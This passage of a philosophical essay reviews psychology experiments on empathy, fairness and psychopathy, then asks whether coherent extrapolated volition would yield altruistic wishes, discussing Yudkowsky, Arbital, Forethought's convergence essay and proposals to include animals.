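A student who only wanted to end her own discomfort could do so by leaving. Most of those who thought Elaine was different left when they could. Those who thought she was similar usually offered to help even when leaving was easy, as we would expect if they wanted Elaine's shocks to stop. Each group had only 11 students, but the difference is large.

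The experiment is good evidence that concern for a stranger can motivate people. It is much weaker evidence that knowing about suffering can, because every student watched the same tape, and nine of the 11 who thought Elaine was unlike them and were free to leave did not offer to help. Royce might say that those nine hadn't fully grasped her pain, since people may find it easier to imagine the feelings of someone like themselves. Batson's results can't rule this out, because he didn't test how well the students understood what Elaine felt.

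In 1983 Batson and his colleagues told students that the shocks would be clearly painful. Even students who mostly felt concern for Elaine now tended to leave if they could. An impartial student would have taken the shocks if they hurt Elaine more than they would hurt the student.

In many later experiments, researchers told some participants to imagine how a person in need felt and told others to stay objective. The first group usually reported more empathic concern. But McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, points out that this comparison can't show whether imagining raised concern or staying objective lowered it. Finding out requires a third group that gets no instructions. McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined the results of experiments of this kind. Compared with no instructions, instructions to stay objective reduced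 concern, but instructions to imagine the person's feelings did not significantly increase it. Perhaps most people already imagine a sufferer's feelings without prompting, in which case asking them to try harder may not teach them much.

### Helping someone who seems like part of oneself

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, accepted that people who feel more empathic concern help more, but doubted that this help is selfless. They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. The students chose how much they would do to help, from options that included doing nothing, handing over an apartment guide, and having the person to stay for a week. They also rated their empathic concern and their sense of "oneness", or how much they felt they overlapped with the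 other person.

In this study and two others, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account. Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that people help others in whom they see part of themselves. They meant that the line between a person's own identity and the other person's becomes less clear, not that people mistake someone else's pain for their own.

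The students only said what they would do, which is much easier than letting a friend stay for a week. Batson's team replied in 1997 that the studies had confused several factors and reported new experiments that supported his view. Neuberg and colleagues answered with further data and reanalyses in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* (1997). They maintained that oneness explains help that demands a lot from the helper, and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help.

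May argues that the numbers aren't enough to determine people's motives. Suppose a woman takes in her evicted brother because she feels close to him. She may still simply want him to have somewhere to live. To show that her motive isn't altruistic, Cialdini would also have to show that she is trying to benefit herself.

May seems right about this, but the studies still count against impartiality. If people help because of oneness, they will do much less for strangers, in whom they see little of themselves.

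### Moving one child up the waiting list

Empathic concern can also make people less fair. Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, had 60 students listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. The students could move her to the front of the queue, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. Of the students told to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her, compared with 33% of those told to listen objectively.

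The students who moved Sheri may not have thought this was fair. In the paper's other experiment, participants who favoured someone they felt empathy for agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy gave them a motive to help one person, which sometimes outweighed their wish to be just.

Someone who thinks full knowledge leads to impartiality could reply that these students had vividly imagined only one child. Suppose Sheri's need has a strength of 5 and another child's has a strength of 7, and that imagining a child's feelings makes the need seem stronger by 3. If the students imagine only Sheri's feelings, they put her first, 8 to 7. If they imagine both children's feelings, they correctly put the other child first, 10 to 8. This explanation is plausible, but imagining every child's feelings would solve the problem only if it added about the same amount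 to each child's need, including that of any child the students dislike.

### Watching a cheat in pain

Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, studied how people react to the pain of someone they dislike. The volunteers, 16 men and 16 women, first played a money game with two actors. A volunteer could send an actor 10 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the actor then decided how much to send back. One actor was generous and the other kept nearly everything.

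The volunteer then lay in a brain scanner with an actor on each side. The volunteer could see all three people's hands, and a coloured arrow showed whose hand was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. When the fair player was in pain, regions that respond to a person's own pain became more active in both men and women. When the cheat was in pain, the women's response was only slightly weaker, but the men showed no increase. In the men, a region linked to reward was also more active when the cheat was in pain than when the fair player was, especially in those who said they wanted revenge.

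The arrows gave the volunteers the same information about both players, but the volunteers liked one more than the other. So if the scans are a guide to what the men felt, learning that someone was in pain did not automatically make them sympathetic.

Pearce could say, perhaps correctly, that the men misrepresented the cheat's pain, since the brain regions that respond to pain showed little activity. But he would then have to accept that dislike can stop people from representing pain properly, even when they know it is happening. A man might have to stop resenting the cheat before he could fully imagine the cheat's pain, in which case his attitude would have to change before he could gain the knowledge.

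We shouldn't rely too heavily on the scans, because activity in a reward region doesn't prove that someone is pleased, and none of the volunteers had a chance to help or hurt anyone. Singer and her colleagues also warn that the sex difference needs confirming. The women might have reacted differently if the cheat had faced a financial punishment instead of a physical one.

### What psychopathic offenders do when asked to empathize

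Psychopathic people are a harder test. They may hurt others because they don't represent other people's pain, or because they represent it but don't care. *Not By Empathy Alone*, a collection of extracts from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, notes that psychopathic people are poor at recognizing fear and sadness, which fits Pearce's view that callous people misunderstand what others feel.

In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched short films of hands touching, including some in which one hand hurt the other. At first the offenders showed weaker activity than the others in brain regions that were active when similar things happened to their own hands. The researchers then told everyone to empathize with the people in the films. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2013) that the differences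 between the groups "almost entirely disappeared".

Most earlier studies had asked psychopathic people only to look at pictures. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that this shows how they usually respond, but not how they can respond. Meffert's results suggest that they may be able to represent another person's pain but seldom do so unless asked. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it is based only on brain activity. The experiment also did not test whether the offenders treated anyone better afterwards.

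Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) got a less hopeful result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of everyday injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or, at other times, to somebody else. The 37 most psychopathic prisoners showed typical brain responses when they imagined being hurt themselves. When they imagined another person being hurt, their responses were unusual, and the more callous and manipulative the prisoners were, the weaker the activity in two brain regions involved in emotion.

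This is roughly the gap between steps A and B in the argument from knowledge. A prisoner may easily imagine a trapped finger as his own and want to avoid it, but feel little about someone else's. Hare would point out that the researchers asked the prisoners only to imagine being in the situation, not having another person's character and desires, though that probably makes little difference for a trapped finger.

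*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a 2025 study of people with dementia, found that patients with more psychopathic traits were less averse to harming others in an experimental task. The link between these traits and aversion to harming themselves fell just short of statistical significance, so the results don't clearly separate concern for others from concern for oneself.

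The brain evidence is also less consistent than Meffert's and Decety's experiments suggest. Nummenmaa and colleagues (2021) showed violent films to psychopathic offenders and found stronger responses than normal in the insula and cingulate cortex, two regions researchers usually associate with empathy for pain. Activity in these regions can probably reflect something else, such as excitement, since it seems unlikely that these men felt the victims' pain unusually strongly.

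### People who feel what they see

Pearce's superintelligence would share everyone's feelings, much as people with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch when they see someone else being touched. If he is right that sharing others' feelings makes one kinder, people with this condition should be kinder than average.

In 2007 Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward gave an empathy questionnaire to ten people with the condition. The ten reported stronger emotional reactions to other people than a comparison group did, but no greater skill at working out what others were thinking. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a larger group in 2016 and found no sign of heightened empathy. Some of the people in their study were also autistic.

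In 2019 Kalliopi Ioumpa and colleagues also studied behavior, asking 18 women who feel the touch or pain they see in others to divide money between themselves and another player. These women gave away more than women without the condition and scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. This is the best support for Pearce among these studies, but no one was in pain during the money game, so feeling the other player's pain can't explain the women's generosity. They may have been kinder in general, or behaved as they thought the researchers expected.

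People who experience something like shared touch can also have less concern for others. For *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, researchers stimulated male students' right hands and measured how pictures of hands, some of them in painful situations, changed the brain's response to the touch. Only students with many psychopathic traits showed a significant change that was specific to pain, yet they reported less empathic concern than the others. A student whose brain reacts to the sight of an injured hand may still not want to help the injured person. But a change in the response to touch is much less than feeling someone's pain in full, so Pearce could still be right about a mind that fully felt others' pain.

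### Does empathy make people worse?

The psychologist Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz think we should rely much less on empathy, by which they mean feeling what you think another person feels. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) sets out Bloom's case. He argues that empathy works like a spotlight, so we care about whoever is in front of us and ignore people we can't see or don't identify with. It also doesn't reflect how many people are affected, because nobody can empathize with more than one or two people at once. Anger on behalf of someone close to us can even lead to violence against others. Bloom prefers a more detached compassion guided by reasoning.

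Prinz adds that people feel more empathy for those they find similar, nearby or appealing. In a 2005 study by Stürmer and colleagues, participants read about someone who might have hepatitis. Their empathy led them to offer support only if the person shared their sexual orientation. Prinz also compares the huge response in the United States to Hurricane Katrina, which killed 1,836 people, with the slight attention Americans paid a year later to an earthquake in Java that killed 5,782.

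He also argues that empathy is a weak motive, especially when helping is costly, and that other emotions motivate people more strongly. He cites an experiment in which 87.5% of people who found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who found nothing. Later researchers failed to repeat this result, so it is poor evidence. Persson and Savulescu also point out that Prinz's two complaints conflict, because empathy must move people to act if it leads them to favour Sheri over needier children.

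Persson, one of Hare's critics, and Savulescu think we should correct empathy instead of doing without it. They say that empathizing with someone means imagining having that person's feelings, which doesn't require having them. We do this automatically for people we like, but we can also choose to do it. If you learn that you will be in severe pain a year from now, you may barely react. But you can remind yourself that the pain will be just as bad when it comes, and deliberately picture it until you are motivated to make a dentist's appointment. Similarly, someone who is repelled by a dirty or disfigured man can reflect that this doesn't make his suffering any less bad, and then try to imagine it. For a large group, we can imagine what one person is going through and remind ourselves that each of the others suffers just as much.

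This seems a sensible way to become fairer. But Persson and Savulescu admit that the resulting concern will probably still be weaker than our concern for people we like, and that we have to want to make the effort. The method also relies on the judgment that the man's suffering is as bad as anyone else's. A person who thinks a cheat deserves to suffer has no such reason to picture the cheat's pain more vividly. So moral judgment corrects much of the bias, and imagination gives that judgment more influence over what people do.

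Kidder (2021) argues in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry* that we construct emotions from concepts learned through experience, so we find it hard to empathize with people whose lives differ greatly from ours. A man who has never been homeless may have only a crude idea of what it is like to fear the night, but he can refine it by listening to people who have slept outside. If Kidder is right, some bias comes from ignorance, and learning more would reduce it. But he recommends empathy mainly as a way to test our own values, so his argument doesn't show that the man will give homeless people's interests the same weight as his own.

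### Unusually altruistic people

In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists (people who try to give where their money will do the most good), and 176 people from the general population. The organ donors tended to be better at empathizing, and the effective altruists tended to reason better. Both groups gave away much more than the general population did. The effective altruists reported giving 15.5% of their income and the organ donors 10.5%.

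The researchers also tested how participants weighed strangers' interests against those of people closer to them. In one task, participants chose between a small sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who might be a close friend or a distant stranger. The organ donors gave up money more often than the effective altruists, and both groups did so more often than the general population. Across the study, empathy and reasoning each predicted fairer and more effective giving, and people who had both were often the most willing to help impartially.

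These results count against Bloom's and Prinz's suggestion that empathy mainly gets in the way of impartiality. But the study can't show that empathy made anyone generous, since people who care about strangers may also practise imagining what strangers feel. It also measured participants' general ability to empathize, not how much they knew about the people they helped. Even the effective altruists kept most of their income, so they presumably still gave extra weight to themselves or their families.

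### What can a glimpse show?

Participants in these experiments learned very little about other people. Batson's students watched Elaine for a few minutes and knew almost nothing about the rest of her life, and Singer's volunteers saw a hand and an arrow. Hare, Royce and Pearce made claims about complete knowledge, in Hare's case of the preferences of everyone affected, so they don't have to accept that fully informed people would behave like these participants.

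We also can't extrapolate from the effect of a little knowledge to the effect of full knowledge. Suppose people ordinarily give a stranger's interests a tenth of the weight they give their own, and an hour imagining the stranger's life raises this to three tenths. A second hour might raise it to five tenths or make no difference. The Sheri experiment suggests that knowing a little about one person can even make people less impartial than knowing nothing about that person.

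The experiments are more useful against claims about ordinary understanding. They make it hard to believe that everyone who learns of another's pain and understands it reasonably well will want to relieve it. They also show that people's responses depend on more than information, including whether they like the sufferer and how much they would have to give up to help. A better experiment would teach participants about several people in equal detail, including someone they disliked, check how accurately they understood each person's feelings, and then ask them to give up something of their own to help. If participants who understood everyone equally well still did less for the person they disliked, we would have a reason to doubt that more knowledge alone would make them impartial.

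## Would extrapolated human volitions become altruistic?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on predicting what people would want if they were taught everything about each other, though no experimenter can teach them all this. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models each living person in detail, then estimates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into that person's mind, gave them a year to think, and let them grow up for another fifty years.

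### Where Yudkowsky looked for kindness

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky expected kindness to come mainly from people being "more the people we wished we were" and having "grown up farther together", rather than from knowing more. The paper illustrates "knew more" with Fred, who is mistaken about which box holds a diamond. Correcting his mistake doesn't change his values.

Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be better with Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but the AI finds that Fred made up this reason and simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Learning about his motives might help Fred, but he changes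 because he already wants to stop hating. If he were proud of his hatred, he could learn the same facts and still want Steve dead.

The condition about growing up together is partly meant to capture the social influences that make people nicer. Social influences can also make people nastier, and Yudkowsky suggests that our volitions might reject some of them, such as trash-talk television. He writes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", but adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

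Yudkowsky answered people who think everyone else is rotten by arguing that anyone who recoils from an imagined horrible outcome is using a standard that comes from a human mind, so extrapolation can find it there. This is reassuring only if most people share the standard. He worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out nice when extrapolated. The other 80% might pass a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would not hurt any of the voters, so they would have no selfish reason to oppose it. They might also take away the vote of the 20%, or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too.

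Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a ban into the design, because programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world. Instead, he allowed them an off switch, such as a Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the judge said no, the programmers could extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with "an initial push toward altruism", or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. He would let them try about three designs, since programmers who went through sixteen would be choosing the outcome themselves.

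A later account of CEV on Arbital supposes that 90% of people are "selfish bastards" who would legalize owning artificial people as slaves. It proposes giving the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on everyone's CEV. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Someone who would ignore others can hardly complain when others ignore that part of him. That is a fair reply, but the resulting altruism would come from discarding part of his decision-making rather than from what he learned.

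### Who needs other people to be altruistic?

Suppose the driver and the cyclist remain complete egoists after extrapolation, and an AI weighs their wishes by strength. If the cyclist's wish is stronger, the AI leaves the bicycle alone, as an impartial agent would. A CEV can therefore be impartial among the people it extrapolates even if none of them is impartial.

Altruism matters most for those with no vote, such as the minds in Yudkowsky's torture rule. Suppose ten people vote on this rule. Each gains 1 from being free to use a computer in any way, and the minds they create lose 109 in total. For each voter, the other nine voters gain 9, so everyone else has a net loss of 100. Two voters give everyone else's interests 2% of the weight they give their own, so each opposes the rule with a strength of 1 (1 − 2 = −1). The other eight care only about themselves, so each supports it with a strength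 of 1. The total is 8 − 2 = +6, so the rule passes.

The table shows what might happen if all ten learned exactly what the victims would go through.

| Effect of full knowledge | Two caring voters | Eight selfish voters | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes impartial | −99 each | −99 each | −990 | torture forbidden |
| Existing concern grows fivefold | −9 each | +1 each | −10 | torture forbidden |
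| Nobody's concern changes | −1 each | +1 each | +6 | torture allowed |
| One selfish voter also learns to enjoy cruelty more | −1 each | +1 for seven, +5 for one | +10 | torture allowed |

If knowledge makes everyone impartial, the vote is unanimous, so it hardly matters how the AI combines people's wishes. They would also want it to share out resources without favouring anyone. Hare's or Royce's argument would lead us to hope for this outcome.

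If knowledge only amplifies the concern people already have, the result depends on how much it amplifies that concern and how the votes are counted. The two caring voters win because the AI counts the strength of their wishes, but they would lose a simple majority vote by eight to two. They would also lose if knowledge only doubled their concern, since the total would then be +2. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also suggested that forbidding something should take less agreement than bringing it about, which could let the two block the rule even without more knowledge. But in the same paper he decided such rules might not belong in the first version of a CEV.

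People can also care more about others and stay partial. If a mother comes to care five times as much about both her son and a stranger's son, she still favours her own by the same ratio. Other parents favour their own children, so these wishes partly cancel, leaving a shared wish for children to do well. Yudkowsky argues similarly that the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This is plausible when both sides of a feud have votes, but hatred also adds up when many people hate the same small group, or beings with no vote.

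If knowledge leaves selfish people selfish, the voters may still live very well, because each has a vote to protect him. The created minds suffer out of sight. Knowledge could make things worse for them by showing a cruel voter what hurts most, though he would not get his way if enough other voters cared about them.

These effects could all occur in the same population. The same information may even affect one person differently depending on who is suffering, as it did the men in Singer's experiment.

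### What philosophers expect informed people to want

Hare took the test of exposing preferences to logic and facts from Richard Brandt, who called his version cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts, and the desires that survive are rational. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt acknowledged that this might not make a selfish person benevolent. His admission is worth taking seriously because he was a utilitarian and had every reason to welcome the opposite result, but it is a prediction rather than a finding.

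Brandt argued that a perfectly benevolent and rational person would support whichever moral system could be expected to produce the most happiness for all sentient creatures. Piper objects that this is a tautology, since the person wants to maximize happiness from the start. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper concludes that the choice is explained by the person's prior benevolence rather than by Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy.

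Piper adds that the therapy might make a kind person selfish. Someone might be benevolent because she has a sunny view of human beings as naturally entitled to happiness, and might give up that view after facing the facts. Pearce's remark that most relationships would collapse if we could read each other's minds raises a similar possibility. If so, a CEV could be less altruistic than the people it started from. But a person might also excuse more in others once she knew why they behaved as they did. Neither Piper nor Pearce gives evidence about which effect would be stronger.

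In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would all want done in our circumstances if we were fully rational. Moral arguments tend to bring people to agree, and he took this as some evidence that fully rational people's desires would converge. David Sobel, who also doubted that one mind could know every life, disputed this in 1999. Even if Smith was right, convergence would not guarantee altruism, because fully rational people might all agree that each person should look after himself.

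Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with advanced AI would bring about a very good future, gives several reasons to distrust present agreement. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. People also conform to avoid trouble. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Finally, people have not reflected very much so far, and their views may diverge as they reflect more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but they could be far apart after 100 miles.

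The essay's main argument has two cases, depending on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange that people are not moved by them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people have to make many choices as they reflect, such as which intuitions to give up for a simpler theory, and there is little reason to expect them all to choose alike. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best.

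Forethought's argument is a good one against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, but a CEV needs much less agreement. In Arbital's example, people all want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the first and not interfere with the second. People might similarly agree that nobody should torture artificial minds while disagreeing about almost everything else. The argument therefore counts more heavily against full impartiality, which requires people to agree on exact weights, than against a basic concern for others.

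### Would people accept what their better-informed selves wanted?

Many people may not care what they would want after such reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject the idea, expect their views to stay the same, or see their idealized self as an "undesirably alien creature". It connects this last worry with an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same.

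A CEV would not need to persuade anybody, because it acts on what people would want, not on what they accept now. But Yudkowsky also wanted each volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so people's present attitudes would partly determine the result. A man who thinks that caring equally about strangers would be a kind of madness might not want an impartial version of himself to count as him.

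People who care only a little about others might still give away most of their money if they were rich enough. Forethought discusses the argument that people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves but can always help more people. Suppose an extra pound spent on yourself is worth 1/x to you when you already spend x pounds on yourself, and a pound given away is always worth 1/1,000 to you. You would then spend your first £1,000 on yourself and give away the rest, which is nothing if you have £500 and 99.9% of your money if you have £1 million. An AI might make everyone extremely rich, in which case even people who care only faintly about others could use most of the world's resources to help them.

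The calculation assumes that people eventually run out of selfish wishes, but Forethought doubts that this is necessarily true. Someone might want to own ever more galaxies as collector's items, or a bigger art installation than a rival's. Billionaires' current giving is not very encouraging. At a 5% return, their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that.

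A caring minority could also bargain. Forethought suggests that if most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a few wanted to fill the universe with happiness, the few could take the other galaxies. Both groups might get nearly everything they wanted without anyone becoming more altruistic.

Bargaining also rewards people who want to do harm. In one proposal, people negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this proposal from Thomas Cederborg in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven for everyone, with a value of 1, and the other 1% would create a hell for everyone else, 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. Failing to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the 99%, slightly worse than getting nothing. The spiteful 1% could therefore demand control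 of all resources in return for doing no harm. The altruism of the 99% would not protect them, and the designer would have to choose a different starting point for the negotiations.

### How vividly should the models know about suffering?

The designer of a CEV has to decide what "knew more" includes. Arbital's version requires only knowledge that a person could learn from a file. The designer could also require each modelled person to imagine other people's suffering as vividly as Firth's ideal observer would.

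Leaving out vivid acquaintance with suffering may not be neutral. A modelled person who learned about every famine only from statistics might care less than the real person, who once saw a starving child. Similarly, people in the experiments that McAuliffe and colleagues combined cared less when told to stay objective. But requiring vivid acquaintance may select for altruism. A critic could say that the designer wanted altruistic volitions and picked the kind of knowledge most likely to produce them.

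Yudkowsky considers a blunter way to do this, extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He rejects it because the designer's opinion that compassion is better than hatred is one of the judgments a CEV is supposed to examine. He recommends that designers ask what advice they would give to al-Qaeda programmers building an AI who sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and then follow that advice themselves. A designer might well advise the programmers to make every modelled person vividly aware of what victims of terrorism suffer, but the programmers might advise the designer to do the same with the experience of feeling close to God.

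A rule that both sides could accept would have to cover all experiences equally. The modelled people would then know the victim's agony, the believer's devotion and the torturer's enjoyment. This seems easier to defend than leaving experiences out, because a person who has never imagined the victim's position lacks knowledge that "knew more" ought to include. The designer would still have decisions to make, because someone who imagines a torturer's enjoyment might be disgusted by it or acquire a taste for it. The order in which he imagines things might also matter, as it did for the mind that lived through the turbulence. Yudkowsky's objection to direct empathy also applies here.

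The designer could instead let people choose what to learn. But Forethought points out that people may avoid facts that would move them to act against their own interests, and suggests this may be why we dislike lectures about giving to charity. If selfish people can decline to learn what suffering is like, many of them will stay selfish. If the designer makes their models learn it anyway, these people might disown the resulting volitions.

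### Animals and other beings without a vote

Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the volitions of living humans only, so it protects animals only as far as humans would come to care about them. Forethought notes that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and arguing for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings. He asks us to imagine a CEV that included only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI. They might come to care about everyone else, but we would not want to depend on it. Moret thinks animals have even more reason to worry, because people tend to care less about those who are unlike them, and because humans already cause enormous suffering for the taste of meat. Humans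 with a powerful AI might also spread wildlife to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds.

Arbital gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out. If we ought to care about them, extrapolating our volitions will reveal this and lead us to protect them. If the designers include them from the start and that is a mistake, it may be impossible to undo. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange wishes, and they could outvote us and choose to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. Finally, a few people who strongly oppose cruelty should be able to prevent it, since hardly anyone will gain much from hurting animals once an AI can supply everything else. The ten-voter example supports this last argument, because if each voter gained only 0.1 from the torture rule, the two caring voters would defeat it without learning anything new.

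Moret replies that the possibility of being wrong about animals is a reason to include them, because excluding a being that can suffer may do it great harm. He expects the victims' desire not to suffer to outweigh dangerous wishes such as a predator's desire to hunt. Newly created beings would count as soon as they existed, so if people began a simulation full of suffering, its inhabitants' wishes would count towards stopping it. He would not count beings before they exist, because the AI could then make its task easier by planning to create vast numbers of minds that were easy to please.

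If it worked, Moret's proposal would make animals much safer without making humans more altruistic, because the animals' own votes would protect them, as the cyclist's did. But somebody with power over the AI would have to care enough about animals to give them those votes. It is also unclear what extrapolating a squirrel means. Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, and one that understood the choices facing a civilization might retain very little of the original. He concludes only that there are strong reasons for his proposal, which other reasons may outweigh. For example, a small error in an AI designed to create and care for digital minds could produce a vast number that suffer, and people who object to giving animals votes might react in ways that leave the animals worse off.

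### What an impartial volition might give up

If knowledge does make everyone impartial, many people would see this as a reason not to listen to their extrapolated selves. In an example from Forethought, you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance and would want to spend the money differently.

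An impartial volition could still let people favor those they love, for example by giving them birthday presents. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV would set a few background rules and leave people to run their own lives, and an impartial agent might approve of this because people with close ties tend to be happier. But those ties would then be safe only as long as they did more good than whatever could replace them, and a woman who loves her husband probably doesn't want his place in her life to depend on that.

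Humanity might be in the same position. Pearce doubts that his superintelligence would keep humans as they are. If extrapolated humans became as impartial as that superintelligence, they would have no special attachment to their own species and might agree with him.

Yudkowsky thought that a good future was bound to contain something that would horrify us. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, he said, would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to them. A Last Judge who saw an impartial world might be just as horrified by how families had changed, and switch the AI off.
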